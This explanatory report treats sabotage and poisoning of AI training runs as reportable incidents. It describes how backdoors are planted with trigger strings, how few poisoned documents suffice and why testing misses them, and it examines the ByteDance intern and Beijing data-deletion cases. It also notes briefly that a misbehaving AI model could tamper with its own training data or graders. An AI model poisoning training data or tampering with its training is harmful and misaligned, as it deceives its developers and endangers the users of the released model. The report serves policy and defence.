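# Sabotage and poisoning of AI training runs as reportable incidents

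## How a training run can be tampered with, and what reporting is for

A large AI model gets its abilities from a training run, a computation that works through a mass of data and adjusts the numbers inside the model until it does its task well. A run usually takes days to months on many processors. Training sabotage is deliberate interference with a run by someone who has access to its code, data, machines or results, typically an employee. Data poisoning is placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. It needs no inside access, because much of the data comes from the public web. An employee who poisons the data commits both. The damage ranges from a few weeks of wasted computing to a released model with a hidden behaviour.

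Other industries have long had rules on which incidents they must report and to whom. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of these industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. The rules are much less clear when someone damages a model during training. The event might count as a computer security breach, an "AI incident" as newer laws and databases define it, both, or neither.

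### From raw data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, divides development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. The model's behaviour is stored in these weights rather than written as instructions, so anyone who copies them has the model, and changing them can change what it does.

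Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of worked examples, human ratings of the model's answers, or maths and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Along the way they save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. At the end they release the model. In a closed release, the weights stay on the company's machines and customers use the model over the internet. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run or alter them.

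An outsider has the best chance of tampering with a training run during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this stage from later ones because anyone can put a page on the web, whereas attacking later stages requires access that ordinary web users lack. But Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, compare poisoning web pages to "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the pages get past the filters or whether the model learns the intended lesson from them.

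Outsiders can sometimes gain some of an insider's influence over training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that when companies train on users' thumbs-up ratings, a patient group of users can reward bad answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, write that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors and that an attacker might become one of them, though they say there is less research on how practical this is. A hacker with an engineer's stolen password can do most of what the engineer can.

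Insiders can tamper with a training run at every stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists some of the possible targets: artificially generated training data, the environments where a model learns by trial and error, the tests, the training code, and the automated graders that score a model's answers. A misbehaving AI model could tamper with the same things, since developers now use models to produce and grade training material. An insider could also train a bad model separately and replace the real model's weights with its weights.

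Saved checkpoints give the developer some protection. Directly scrambling the weights causes a sudden jump in the model's error rate, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to stand out against the record of earlier checkpoints. They recommend detecting a swap with checksums, short codes calculated from a file that no longer match once the file changes. Neither method helps much against poisoned data, because the company's own process produces the poisoned model, with a valid checksum and, quite possibly, an ordinary-looking training record.

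### A backdoor that speaks German

In a harmless example, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model that continued English text in English and trained it further on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned documents. The poisoned documents taught it to associate a particular string of characters with a change of language. Afterwards the model still continued English text in English, but when the text contained the string, it continued in German. The string is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it activates is called a backdoor.

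They measured how often the trigger worked, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar but incorrect string. The last two measures show why ordinary testing misses backdoors. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally, and even a close guess may reveal nothing. An attacker with worse intentions would replace German with insecure computer code, or with obedience to requests that the model normally refuses. In another of their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Later training does not reliably remove backdoors either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden model behaviours, describes some that resisted standard safety training.

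The least subtle effect of tampering is a wasted run, in which the computation crashes or the model fails to learn, and the developer throws the result away. The developer loses time, staff effort and computing. This can amount to a great deal of money, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A second possible outcome is a model that works but is generally less accurate or less capable than it should have been. Banerjee and Aarne call this "model sabotage" and think developers can detect it fairly easily with standard tests. That seems right for a broad loss of ability, but a narrow one may be harder to detect. In an explainer republished by ScienceAlert, the computer scientist Seyedali Mirjalili describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 percent of a training set with medical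 misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical tests.

The German-speaking model belongs to neither group, because it behaves normally except when triggered. The difference matters for reporting because a developer knows about a wasted run and will probably notice a badly degraded model, but may unknowingly sell a backdoored one for months. An attack can also shift from one category to another. If engineers spot the degradation halfway through training and start again, the result is a wasted run instead of a worse model.

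### Theft gets most of the attention

Computer security has long classified damage by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that systems work when people need them. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality. Tampering with training generally doesn't expose secrets, but it violates integrity, availability, or both. A backdoor violates a model's integrity but leaves it available. A saboteur who wastes a training run by corrupting its code violates integrity, and also violates availability for as long as the useless computation occupies the company's machines.

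Public discussion of AI security has mostly concerned theft. The best-known study, *Securing AI Model Weights* from the research institute RAND, is about protecting the weights from malicious actors. Banerjee and Aarne, who have a cause to promote, found no equivalent framework for integrity. Integrity has received some attention. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners on the integrity of AI data from development through to operation. Still, the gap is real, and *AI Integrity* itself leaves part of it open. It sets aside bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow a developer down, which very nearly match the definition of a wasted run.

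Banerjee and Aarne regard availability as well covered because outages cost revenue and annoy customers. That reasoning applies to products in use. A ruined training run doesn't interrupt service to customers, and the company has strong commercial reasons to fix the problem without disclosing it.

### Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

Four terms recur in the rules on reporting. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A security incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or information systems. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not yet done so. The distinction between actual and potential harm comes from the OECD, whose *Name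 it to tame it* explains the reasoning.

Definitions of a security incident tend to apply earlier than definitions of an AI incident. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several official definitions of *security incident*, and most of them include occurrences that only "potentially" jeopardise a system, as well as violations of security policy. Under such a definition, the time limit for reporting can start when an insider alters a file. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an AI incident require harm that has already happened. A backdoor that nobody has triggered could therefore count as a security incident but only as an AI hazard.

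Even security definitions can be hard to apply to insiders. Some of the definitions NIST collects require that the person acted "without lawful authority", but an engineer whose job is to edit training code may well have had authority to open the file. The clause on policy violations would probably still cover deliberate sabotage if the company had a policy against it.

Research on the subject is divided in the same way. Wei and Heim describe safety work as protecting people from AI systems and security work as protecting AI systems from people. They limit their study to safety and rights, and exclude cases in which an external actor compromises a system. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in use. Neither study was designed to cover tampering during training, which is a security problem that may become a safety problem a year later in someone else's product.

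### Who could act on the news

According to Wei and Heim, people usually design reporting systems either to learn from mishaps or to hold someone responsible for them. Few systems do both, because people are less candid when they might be fined. American aviation solves this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. The scheme has received more than two million since 1975. When railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more forthcoming.

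A regulator can inspect the developer, order repairs and impose penalties. There is some evidence that reporting to regulators changes behaviour. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10 percent on average. He also found that where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. The comparison with AI is loose because people who use a backdoored model, unlike most victims of identity theft, may not find out.

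The police can preserve evidence and pursue the person responsible, which a regulator of AI companies may have no power to do. But the law may make this difficult. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the employer granted.

Investors can revalue the company if it has lost an expensive run or must withdraw a product. Customers can stop using the model, claim compensation and check the work it has already done for them, such as code now running in their systems.

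Sometimes a tampered model can be removed only by its downstream users, who run, adapt or build on someone else's model. A developer can replace a closed model for everybody overnight but cannot recall open weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes how hard it is to trace the versions once they spread. Each user has to delete or replace their own copy, and a developer without a list of those users can reach them only by telling the public.

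Public warnings also reach attackers. Wei and Heim observe that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks that sharing safety hazards mostly does not. Anyone who learns a backdoor's trigger, for example, can use it on every copy of the model still running. But silence leaves other companies exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, lists other firms in the industry as possible recipients of incident information. They may be the most useful recipients of reports about poisoned web pages, since they can remove the same pages from their own data.

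### Four test cases

Definitions and legal duties are easier to compare when they are applied to the same facts. Four invented cases cover the main combinations of attacker, stage and effect.

1. **Wasted run.** An insider at an AI company alters the training code so that the model stops learning properly. The company discovers the change some weeks later, discards the run and starts again. It releases nothing from the spoiled run, and nobody outside the company suffers direct harm. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with model training in 2024.

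2. **Planted backdoor.** An insider adds examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The model passes its tests and the company releases it. Until someone supplies the phrase, customers get the service they paid for.

3. **Poisoned web data.** An outsider publishes pages designed to teach a model a trigger, and a developer collects them along with a vast number of innocent ones. The outsider has broken into nothing. The developer may not know that the pages are in the data, or whether the model has learned anything from them.

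4. **Tampered copy.** Someone downloads an open-weight model, alters its weights to add a hidden behaviour, and republishes it under a name close to the original. The developer's training run was sound and so is the official version. The danger falls on people who download the wrong file, and the developer has no list of who they are.

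## The ByteDance intern case, 2024 to 2026

The first real event to compare with the test cases took place at ByteDance. In August 2024 the company dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had interned there for about three years, and it later accused him of attacking his own team's model training. The case looks a lot like the wasted run, since an insider interfered with training, colleagues say they lost months to it, and no report describes harm to anyone outside the company.

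The evidence is thin, though. Nearly all public information about the tampering comes from ByteDance, Tian, or former colleagues who say he damaged their work. They all now agree that he deliberately interfered with training jobs, but disagree about how long he did it, what his code did and how much damage it caused. A Beijing court has ruled on the dispute, but ByteDance has appealed.

### The alleged tampering, June to July 2024

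In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused a former intern surnamed Tian of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack the training of a team research project, which wasted resources. ByteDance said Tian, who had worked in its commercial products and technology department, was unhappy with how his team shared out resources. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese technology column, quotes the notice. In the quoted passage, ByteDance does not name the model, describe the code or put a figure on the loss.

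A much fuller version comes from a document that former colleagues began circulating in October 2026. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported its contents in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Three people signed it with their real names. They write that the first target was LlamaGen, an intern-led research project that used no more than 100 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train models. In April 2024 ByteDance decided to invest more in video generation and started a bigger project called Goku. The signatories believe that Tian then turned mainly to Goku, where they describe frequent training failures from May to July.

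The team took a long time to suspect a person, because large training runs also fail through faulty chips, bad data, poorly chosen settings and bugs. Many processors share the work and regularly combine their results, so trouble on a few machines can spoil or stall the whole run. Goku's engineers searched logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the failures on other machines. But the failures came and went, so when training recovered after a change, nobody could be sure that the change had fixed anything.

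According to the document, the team found the altered code by accident on 30 July. It was on one machine, in the DataLoader, the part of the PyTorch software library that feeds training data to a model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found many files in Tian's personal directory that seemed to be for disrupting training. Some dealt with how the machines divide up the data, and others with gradients, the values that determine which way the training algorithm adjusts each weight. The signatories add that Tian had been attending the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong.

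If this chronology is right, the tampering began in the spring, the team was struggling with Goku's failures by May, and it recognised them as an attack only at the end of July. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an attack would not have started until then, although the engineers had been dealing with the effects for months.

### The rumour of October 2024

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August. The story became public in October through rumours on Chinese social media. According to the version PC Gamer summarised, an intern had put malicious code into an AI model, sabotaged 8,000 GPUs and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars.

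ByteDance responded on Toutiao, its own news platform. In Futurism's translation, it said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied any effect on its formal commercial projects, online business or large models. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* quotes the company as saying that he had never been an intern in its AI Lab. ByteDance also called the claims about 8,000 GPUs and the huge loss seriously exaggerated, according to Phoenix (凤凰网) in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

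ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" but gave no figure for the loss. A month later it sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which is the closest it came to giving one. A claimant has little reason to understate its loss, though it may ask only for what it hopes to prove, so the rumoured loss was probably at least nine times too high. The rumoured figure of 8,000 GPUs is harder to check. LlamaGen used at most 100, but there is no published total for Goku, the larger of the two projects.

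Some headlines presented the rumour as fact. In *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Rogelberg (2024) wrote for *Fortune* that the intern "may have caused some real damage", but the headline stated without qualification that he had caused $10 million in damage. The headline of VCPost's *TikTok's Parent Company Fires Intern for Sabotaging Training of Popular AI Model* (2024) went on to identify the model as Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, although the article included the company's assurance that Doubao was intact. Neither ByteDance nor the former colleagues name Doubao as a target.

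The figures probably differ partly because of translation. The Chinese phrase in circulation, 上千万美元, means ten million dollars or more, and English writers translated it as both "$10 million" and "tens of millions".

The rumour persisted after the denial. In October 2026, 雷峰网's profile of Tian, *当年「字节投毒实习生」田柯宇，估值 2 亿美元，要挑战李飞飞做世界模型*, still described him in its introduction as the insider who had single-handedly brought down a big company's computing cluster. Anyone compiling a list of AI incidents from headlines would have recorded a model that no first-hand account mentions and a loss that nobody has substantiated.

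### A lawsuit and a prize

People inside ByteDance told 申妈的朋友圈 that the company first left the matter to Tian's university because he was still a student. They said he then repeatedly denied the attack to outsiders, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. By their account, ByteDance eventually sued because he showed no understanding of what he had done wrong and because it wanted to deter others.

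Tian gives a different account. On a Chinese podcast in October 2026, he said he had never denied his conduct. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, an article by 杨 (2026) for the technology site DoNews, quotes him as saying he had always told the company that he was not the great villain of the rumours, which is different from saying he had done nothing wrong.

Both versions could be partly true, since he might have admitted something to ByteDance while publicly denying the more extreme stories. The claim that he blamed another intern is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but it comes from anonymous insiders on the other side of a lawsuit, so it deserves some caution.

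The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the suit in late November, on the 25th according to 申妈的朋友圈. Besides the 8 million yuan, ByteDance sought a public apology and 20,000 yuan for its expenses, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much money, was unusual.

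On 4 December Yicai reported that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had given a prize to a paper of which Tian was the first of five authors. The paper presents VAR, a method that generates an image by predicting a coarse version and then progressively finer ones. ByteDance, which was suing Tian, had published the paper through its commercial products and technology department, together with Peking University.

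The award has no bearing on whether Tian sabotaged anyone's training. But in their document, his former colleagues make a separate accusation about the VAR project that is in some ways more serious. They say the project used more than a thousand GPUs and that Tian offered colleagues a text-to-image model to try, supposedly the product of that training. They later concluded that it was PixArt, which anyone could download. They also say he had the system add the word "City" to every request, so that colleagues who typed the same request into PixArt would not get matching pictures. By their account, the real VAR model was training badly, and the team had to redo the work.

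Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to these new claims when 凤凰网 published them on 13 October 2026. The claims concern an internal demonstration, and ByteDance's 2024 notice, as quoted, contains nothing similar. If they are true, nobody damaged a training run in this instance, but a team kept using a large amount of compute because of a false result. A company that monitors only for tampering with its code or weights could miss this, because the deception was about which model people were looking at.

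### What the court decided

The case returned to the news because Tian had started a company. Bloomberg reported on 7 October 2026 that investors had put nearly $30 million into it at a valuation of $200 million, according to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The company works on "world models", AI systems that simulate how the physical world behaves.

Bloomberg also saw a ruling in ByteDance's civil suit. According to 凤凰网's account of the Bloomberg report, the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. ByteDance's spokesperson did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the dismissal.

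Phoenix later reported that the court had rejected the claim for 8 million yuan in damages and the demand for a public apology, and that ByteDance had appealed. The appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026.

It isn't clear whether the forfeited wages come on top of the 500,000 yuan. Press accounts present them as separate penalties. But Tian said on the podcast that 500,000 yuan was exactly his pay for three years plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests that the wages are included in the total. He called the sum fair and said he accepted it.

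The date of the ruling is uncertain too. Neither Phoenix's account of the Bloomberg report nor the one by the technology site IT之家 gives it. 杨 says the NeurIPS award came shortly after the judgment, but this is very unlikely because the court had accepted the case only about ten days before the award.

The court awarded ByteDance one sixteenth of the damages it sought, for breach of contract, although the company had sued over a wrongful injury to its interests. The court may have thought that ByteDance had failed to prove its losses, or that the internship agreement already covered the matter, so the reduced award doesn't mean it found the injury to be small. Without the court's reasons, people outside the case can't tell which explanation is right.

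杨 also describes the ruling as putting Tian's conduct below the level of a crime, but a civil court's decision about what an intern owes a company does not settle that question. The court also did not have to consider whether the event was a security incident, or whether anyone outside ByteDance should have been told.

### Ten days or four months

Tian says he was dealing with a bully. On the podcast, he said a new intern took other people's computing resources and then began stopping their programs. He said colleagues complained to the team's leader, but nothing happened. So he asked GPT to write a program that would stop or freeze the new intern's jobs, and he ran it manually about five times in roughly ten days. He called this "simple justice". He told Bloomberg it was a vigilante act and said he would handle things more wisely today.

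He told Bloomberg, with a slightly different emphasis, that he shut down the other intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. On the podcast, he insisted that he was never short of GPUs himself and had not been competing for them. The two accounts are consistent if he wanted the GPUs for his teammates.

They fit less well with am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, in which he tells Bloomberg that he wanted more computing power for his own work, which he thought more valuable. The Hong Kong newspaper took this from a Taiwanese outlet, which cited a Chinese outlet, which cited Bloomberg. The reports that passed through fewer outlets all describe him as acting for others, and they are better evidence.

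ByteDance's and Tian's accounts of the motive are more similar than they sound, since both describe a quarrel over how a team shared its computers. Their accounts of what he did differ much more.

| Whose account | How long | What he did | What it affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June to July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack training | One research project | 申妈的朋友圈 and Futurism |
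| Tian | About ten days, some five times | Used a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs | That intern's experiments | 凤凰网 and 杨 |
| Former colleagues | About four months | Altered data-loading code and kept files for disrupting training | LlamaGen, Goku and some infrastructure staff | 凤凰网 |

The code's effect matters more here than how long he used it. When someone stops a program, its owner can see that it has stopped and restart it, so the loss is mostly one of availability. Someone who alters the gradients or the way data reaches a model can leave the program running while the model learns badly or not at all. The team then loses the computing it has spent and its confidence in every result from the period. The test case describes this kind of wasted run. By Tian's account, the event was much smaller, a handful of interruptions that a careful engineer might have traced within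 days.

The Chinese press regularly uses the word "poisoning" (投毒), but none of these accounts describes data poisoning, and Tian reasonably objects to the term. He is accused of stopping models from learning properly, not of planting a backdoor or adding examples to the training data to teach a model something false.

No independent party has confirmed the duration, the number of projects, the number of processors or the size of the loss. 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of the three signatories, partly through their GitHub pages, and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on Goku. This makes it likely that the document is genuine, but does not show that its contents are correct. The outlet does not report examining the login records or the altered files. The court presumably saw evidence from both sides, but press accounts of its ruling include no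 findings about the code.

Tian's admission that he interfered about five times and wasted people's time can be treated as a minimum, because he had investors to reassure and every reason to play the affair down. The former colleagues are more persuasive about what happened on 30 and 31 July than about the previous four months. ByteDance could quickly verify that code was altered on a particular machine and that a particular user logged in, if it kept its records. It is much harder to show that one man caused months of intermittent failures. The team worked backwards from the files it found, and some of those failures would probably have happened anyway in a project growing as fast as Goku.

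ByteDance's reassurances also rest on its word alone. It told the public that the interference had affected a single research project. The former colleagues count two, and say that Goku mattered to the company's strategy. An infrastructure team called Seed Infra had joined Goku to help keep its training stable, and the former colleagues say that some infrastructure staff lost time as well. Their account doesn't contradict ByteDance's claim that no product was harmed. But ByteDance was trying to calm a rumour in October 2024, and it chose the narrowest description of the interference.

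### Whom ByteDance told

The reports name five recipients, in roughly this order:

- **Peking University.** ByteDance handed the matter to the university after dismissing Tian in August. The insiders who describe this give no exact date.
- **The public.** The company issued its statement in October, once the rumours had spread.
- **Two industry alliances.** By 5 November it had informed the Sunshine Integrity Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance, to translate their names literally. It may have done so earlier.
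- **Its own staff.** The notice of 5 November went to all employees.
- **The court.** ByteDance brought its suit in late November.

These reports don't mention any regulator. That is weak evidence that none knew, since a staff notice about a dismissed intern is unlikely to list filings with the authorities, and journalists were mostly interested in Tian. The reports also don't mention ByteDance going to the police. Another Beijing employer went to the police after an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of its data, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026).

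Most of these recipients could do something about Tian, but much less about the method. The university could discipline him, the court could order him to pay damages, and the alliances could presumably alert other companies that might hire him. But another AI developer reading ByteDance's October 2024 statement would have learned only that an intern had interfered with training, not which part of the software to inspect. The detail about the DataLoader comes from Tian's former colleagues, not ByteDance.

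## The Beijing criminal case over deleted training data

Within weeks of ByteDance dismissing its intern in August 2024, an engineer at another Beijing technology company deleted 89 terabytes of a different department's AI models and training data. His employer went to the police, and a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecution office, publicised the outcome on 4 August 2026 as Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026).

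The most detailed account is 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), reprinted from the prosecutors' own newspaper, the *Procuratorate Daily*. It gives the engineer's surname, Wang, but not the company's name. The account comes from the side that won, but the trial court accepted the prosecutors' whole case and an appeal court upheld the result, so it is better supported than anything ByteDance or its former interns have told the press.

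### Seventeen hours of deletion

Wang joined the company in January 2024 to work on AI-generated short dramas. His department kept its files on a group of servers called cluster A. During a reorganisation that summer, the department told its staff three times to move their files to a new cluster B, and warned them that they would then lose the right to use cluster A. Everyone, including Wang, replied that they had received the message.

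At about four in the afternoon on 3 September, Wang logged in to cluster A with his old username and password, which still worked. He looked for his own department's folder and couldn't find it. He then opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but the system was slow to respond and he cancelled the request. Next he typed a command that deletes every file and subfolder in the current location, with full administrator powers and no confirmation prompt, and then he went home.

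The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff noticed something wrong, traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. The folder held all the games department's development files. They included several models the company had built for rendering and for turning text into 3D objects, and training material the department had accumulated over years, as 星島頭條 reported. Training and all the department's projects stopped. The company dismissed Wang on 4 September. The whole department spent nearly 20 days on recovery and got most of the data back.

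A month after telling Wang's department to leave the cluster, the company still had not closed his account, which could also delete another department's work. Prosecutors later sent the company four recommendations covering access controls, backups, emergency response and staff training, and they say it has acted on them.

### The offence

Prosecutors charged Wang with damaging a computer information system (破坏计算机信息系统罪) under Article 286 of China's Criminal Law. They had to show that he knowingly damaged something the law recognises as such a system, and that the consequences were serious.

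The offence covers deleting, altering or interfering with data and programs. *When a Resigned Developer Deletes Company Data*, a Shanghai case summary on BestHub, a website for programmers, gives the punishment as up to five years in prison for serious damage and more than five for especially serious damage. Wang's sentence of five years and ten months implies that the court put him in the upper range.

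The offence requires serious consequences. In *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定* (2023), the legal scholars Yu Gaizhi and Song Can write that it protects the normal operation of a system, and that disrupting this operation is a crime only when the harm passes a threshold. They also complain that courts tend to fall back on the offence when other charges don't fit, and they want economic loss interpreted more strictly.

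Although the case involved a deleted folder on a company server, the prosecutors treated the status of an AI model as the central legal problem. Chinese regulations define a computer information system as computers and related equipment that collect, process, store, transmit or retrieve information for a purpose and according to rules. The country's top court and top prosecution office have jointly added that the system must be able to process data automatically.

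The prosecutors argued that the model met this definition because it combined hardware, software and data. It ran on cluster A, processed training data according to a learning algorithm, and took instructions from the company's researchers. The prosecutors also pointed out that it could develop abilities beyond its original programming. This seems unnecessary to the argument, since a payroll system processes data automatically without learning anything.

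A technical expert whom the Beijing prosecution office assigned to the case made a narrower and more convincing argument. The model was not yet on the market, but the system for training it was already complete and could process data continuously. Deleting the training data stopped that system from working normally. This argument avoids the awkward question of whether a model is a computer system when it is only a file of weights that nobody is running.

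The prosecutors also held a seminar for specialists in criminal law, computer science and AI on 3 June 2025, a week before they filed charges. Everyone there reportedly agreed that AI models and their training systems qualified. This agreement is not strong evidence because the prosecutors organised the seminar, but the courts reached the same result.

### What Wang knew

Wang said he had deleted the files by mistake. He told investigators that he thought the company had abandoned cluster A, and that he did not know other departments still had data there. This could have been a defence. Yu and Song argue that the accused must know the basic facts that make the harm serious and must understand that it is serious, at least as an ordinary person would.

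Prosecutors searched Wang's phone and found conversations with a man surnamed Gao, who also worked on algorithms and had met Wang online. Wang had agreed to use his employer's data and processors to train models for Gao. He promised to run Gao's work on company resources even though, in another message, he mentioned a colleague who had lost his job for running a task on them. They were still discussing changes to the model on the morning of the deletion.

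The prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for the model he was downloading for this private job. One of them, Gao Leqi, said the messages proved that Wang knew he could be dismissed for such work, and that his defence therefore failed.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The messages show a motive and that Wang knew he was breaking the company's rules, but they do not directly show that he knew the games department still needed its files. Someone who wants storage space might honestly believe that a folder is abandoned.

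His actions that afternoon are better evidence. He opened another department's folder, failed to see what was in it and deleted everything anyway. The notices he had acknowledged were instructions for his own department to leave the cluster, not announcements that the company was closing it. Prosecutors say they also relied on other evidence, which the published account does not describe.

A month after the deletion, Wang wrote to Gao that he would dare to do it again. He more likely meant secretly using company machines than deleting the data, because in the same exchange he regretted that the training had not helped much and wondered whether his next employer would have as many computing resources.

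Wang deleted the games department's files on purpose to get the storage space, and nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he wanted to hurt the department. Some summaries leave out that the deletion was deliberate. DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, which carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, describes an accidental deletion (误删). That was Wang's defence, and the courts rejected it. Anyone who relied on this summary to classify the event would record an accident instead of a crime.

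### The price of 89 terabytes

The company hired an accounting firm, which counted losses of more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing used for the recovery. The trial court ordered Wang to pay the company about 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000).

This is a small sum for an event that stopped a whole department for almost three weeks. It appears to cover only the cost of repairs, not the value of any files the company never recovered or any delay to its products. Counting the wages as a loss is also debatable, since the company would presumably have paid its staff that month anyway.

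The law counts both direct losses and the necessary expense of restoring data and functions. Prosecutors had to argue that the company's spending on computing power belonged in the total. They said the cluster's processors had been working at full capacity before the deletion and stood idle afterwards, and that computing power was a basic input to AI training.

The argument could matter much more in a case like the wasted run, where most of the damage would be spoiled computing. Wang's case does not quite settle the point, because the accountants counted computing the company used to repair the damage, not computing it had already used on a spoiled model. But a court that accepts repair computing as a loss would have little reason to exclude computing used on a spoiled model.

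The trial court convicted Wang on 4 March 2026. He appealed, and the higher court dismissed the appeal on 26 June. It found the facts clear, the evidence sufficient and the sentence appropriate, according to the ruling as quoted in 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

### Prison for one, damages for the other

Wang and the ByteDance intern both interfered with colleagues' work over computing resources. The intern says he stopped another intern's jobs to free processors for his teammates, while Wang wanted storage for an outsider's project. Yet the intern was ordered only to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, subject to ByteDance's appeal. Wang owes less than half that amount but was also sentenced to almost six years in prison.

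Nobody involved has publicly explained the difference, so any explanation is inference. The amount of money at stake doesn't account for it. ByteDance claimed 8 million yuan in damages, nearly forty times what Wang has to pay. Wang's case fell in the upper sentencing range with a loss of 204,000 yuan, so the intern's very likely would have too with a proven loss of 8 million.

The companies' decisions probably mattered most. Wang's employer dismissed him the day after the command started and reported him to the police on 22 October, seven weeks after the deletion. The police arrested him on 27 November, within days of another Beijing court accepting ByteDance's civil suit against its intern. ByteDance had first left it to the intern's university to deal with him, and no published account describes the company going to the police. According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, ByteDance insiders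 told reporters that the company had sued him because he had crossed its security "red line".

ByteDance does report other employees for suspected crimes. IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026) reports that the company dismissed 114 employees for misconduct in the second quarter of 2026, referred eight of them to the judicial authorities on suspicion of crimes, and sued six for seriously harming its interests. A company can't decide that someone is guilty, but the police are unlikely to find out about a sabotaged training run unless the company tells them.

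Wang's conduct was also much easier to prove. Investigators had one command, a login, a known start time and an empty folder. ByteDance's engineers found suspicious code, but the company still had to show which of many intermittent failures the code had caused. The civil court awarded only a small part of what ByteDance sought, so a prosecutor, who would have had to prove the loss to a criminal standard, might have done no better.

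The difference between destroying data and disrupting training may have helped the intern, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Article 286 covers interference as well as deletion. Whether he caused serious damage depends on whose account is right. He admits stopping another intern's jobs about five times, which might not count as serious damage. ByteDance and his former colleagues allege that he made changes to the training code over months, which very probably would.

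The two men's circumstances may also have mattered. ByteDance was dealing with a student, while Wang was an experienced engineer doing secret outside work. Wang also contested the charge to the end. In the Shanghai case that BestHub summarises, a developer surnamed Wu received eleven months for the same offence after confessing, pleading guilty and cooperating. The damage he caused may also have been smaller, so his confession may not explain the whole difference.

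### A charge about machines

The prosecutors' case was about whether the training system worked, what the repairs cost and what Wang knew, so the courts did not need to consider how the deleted models would have behaved. This makes the offence useful for events that happen before a product exists. It applied to Wang even though the models he damaged were unreleased and his employer was the only victim.

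The wasted run fits the same reasoning well, since the altered code stops the training system from doing its job.

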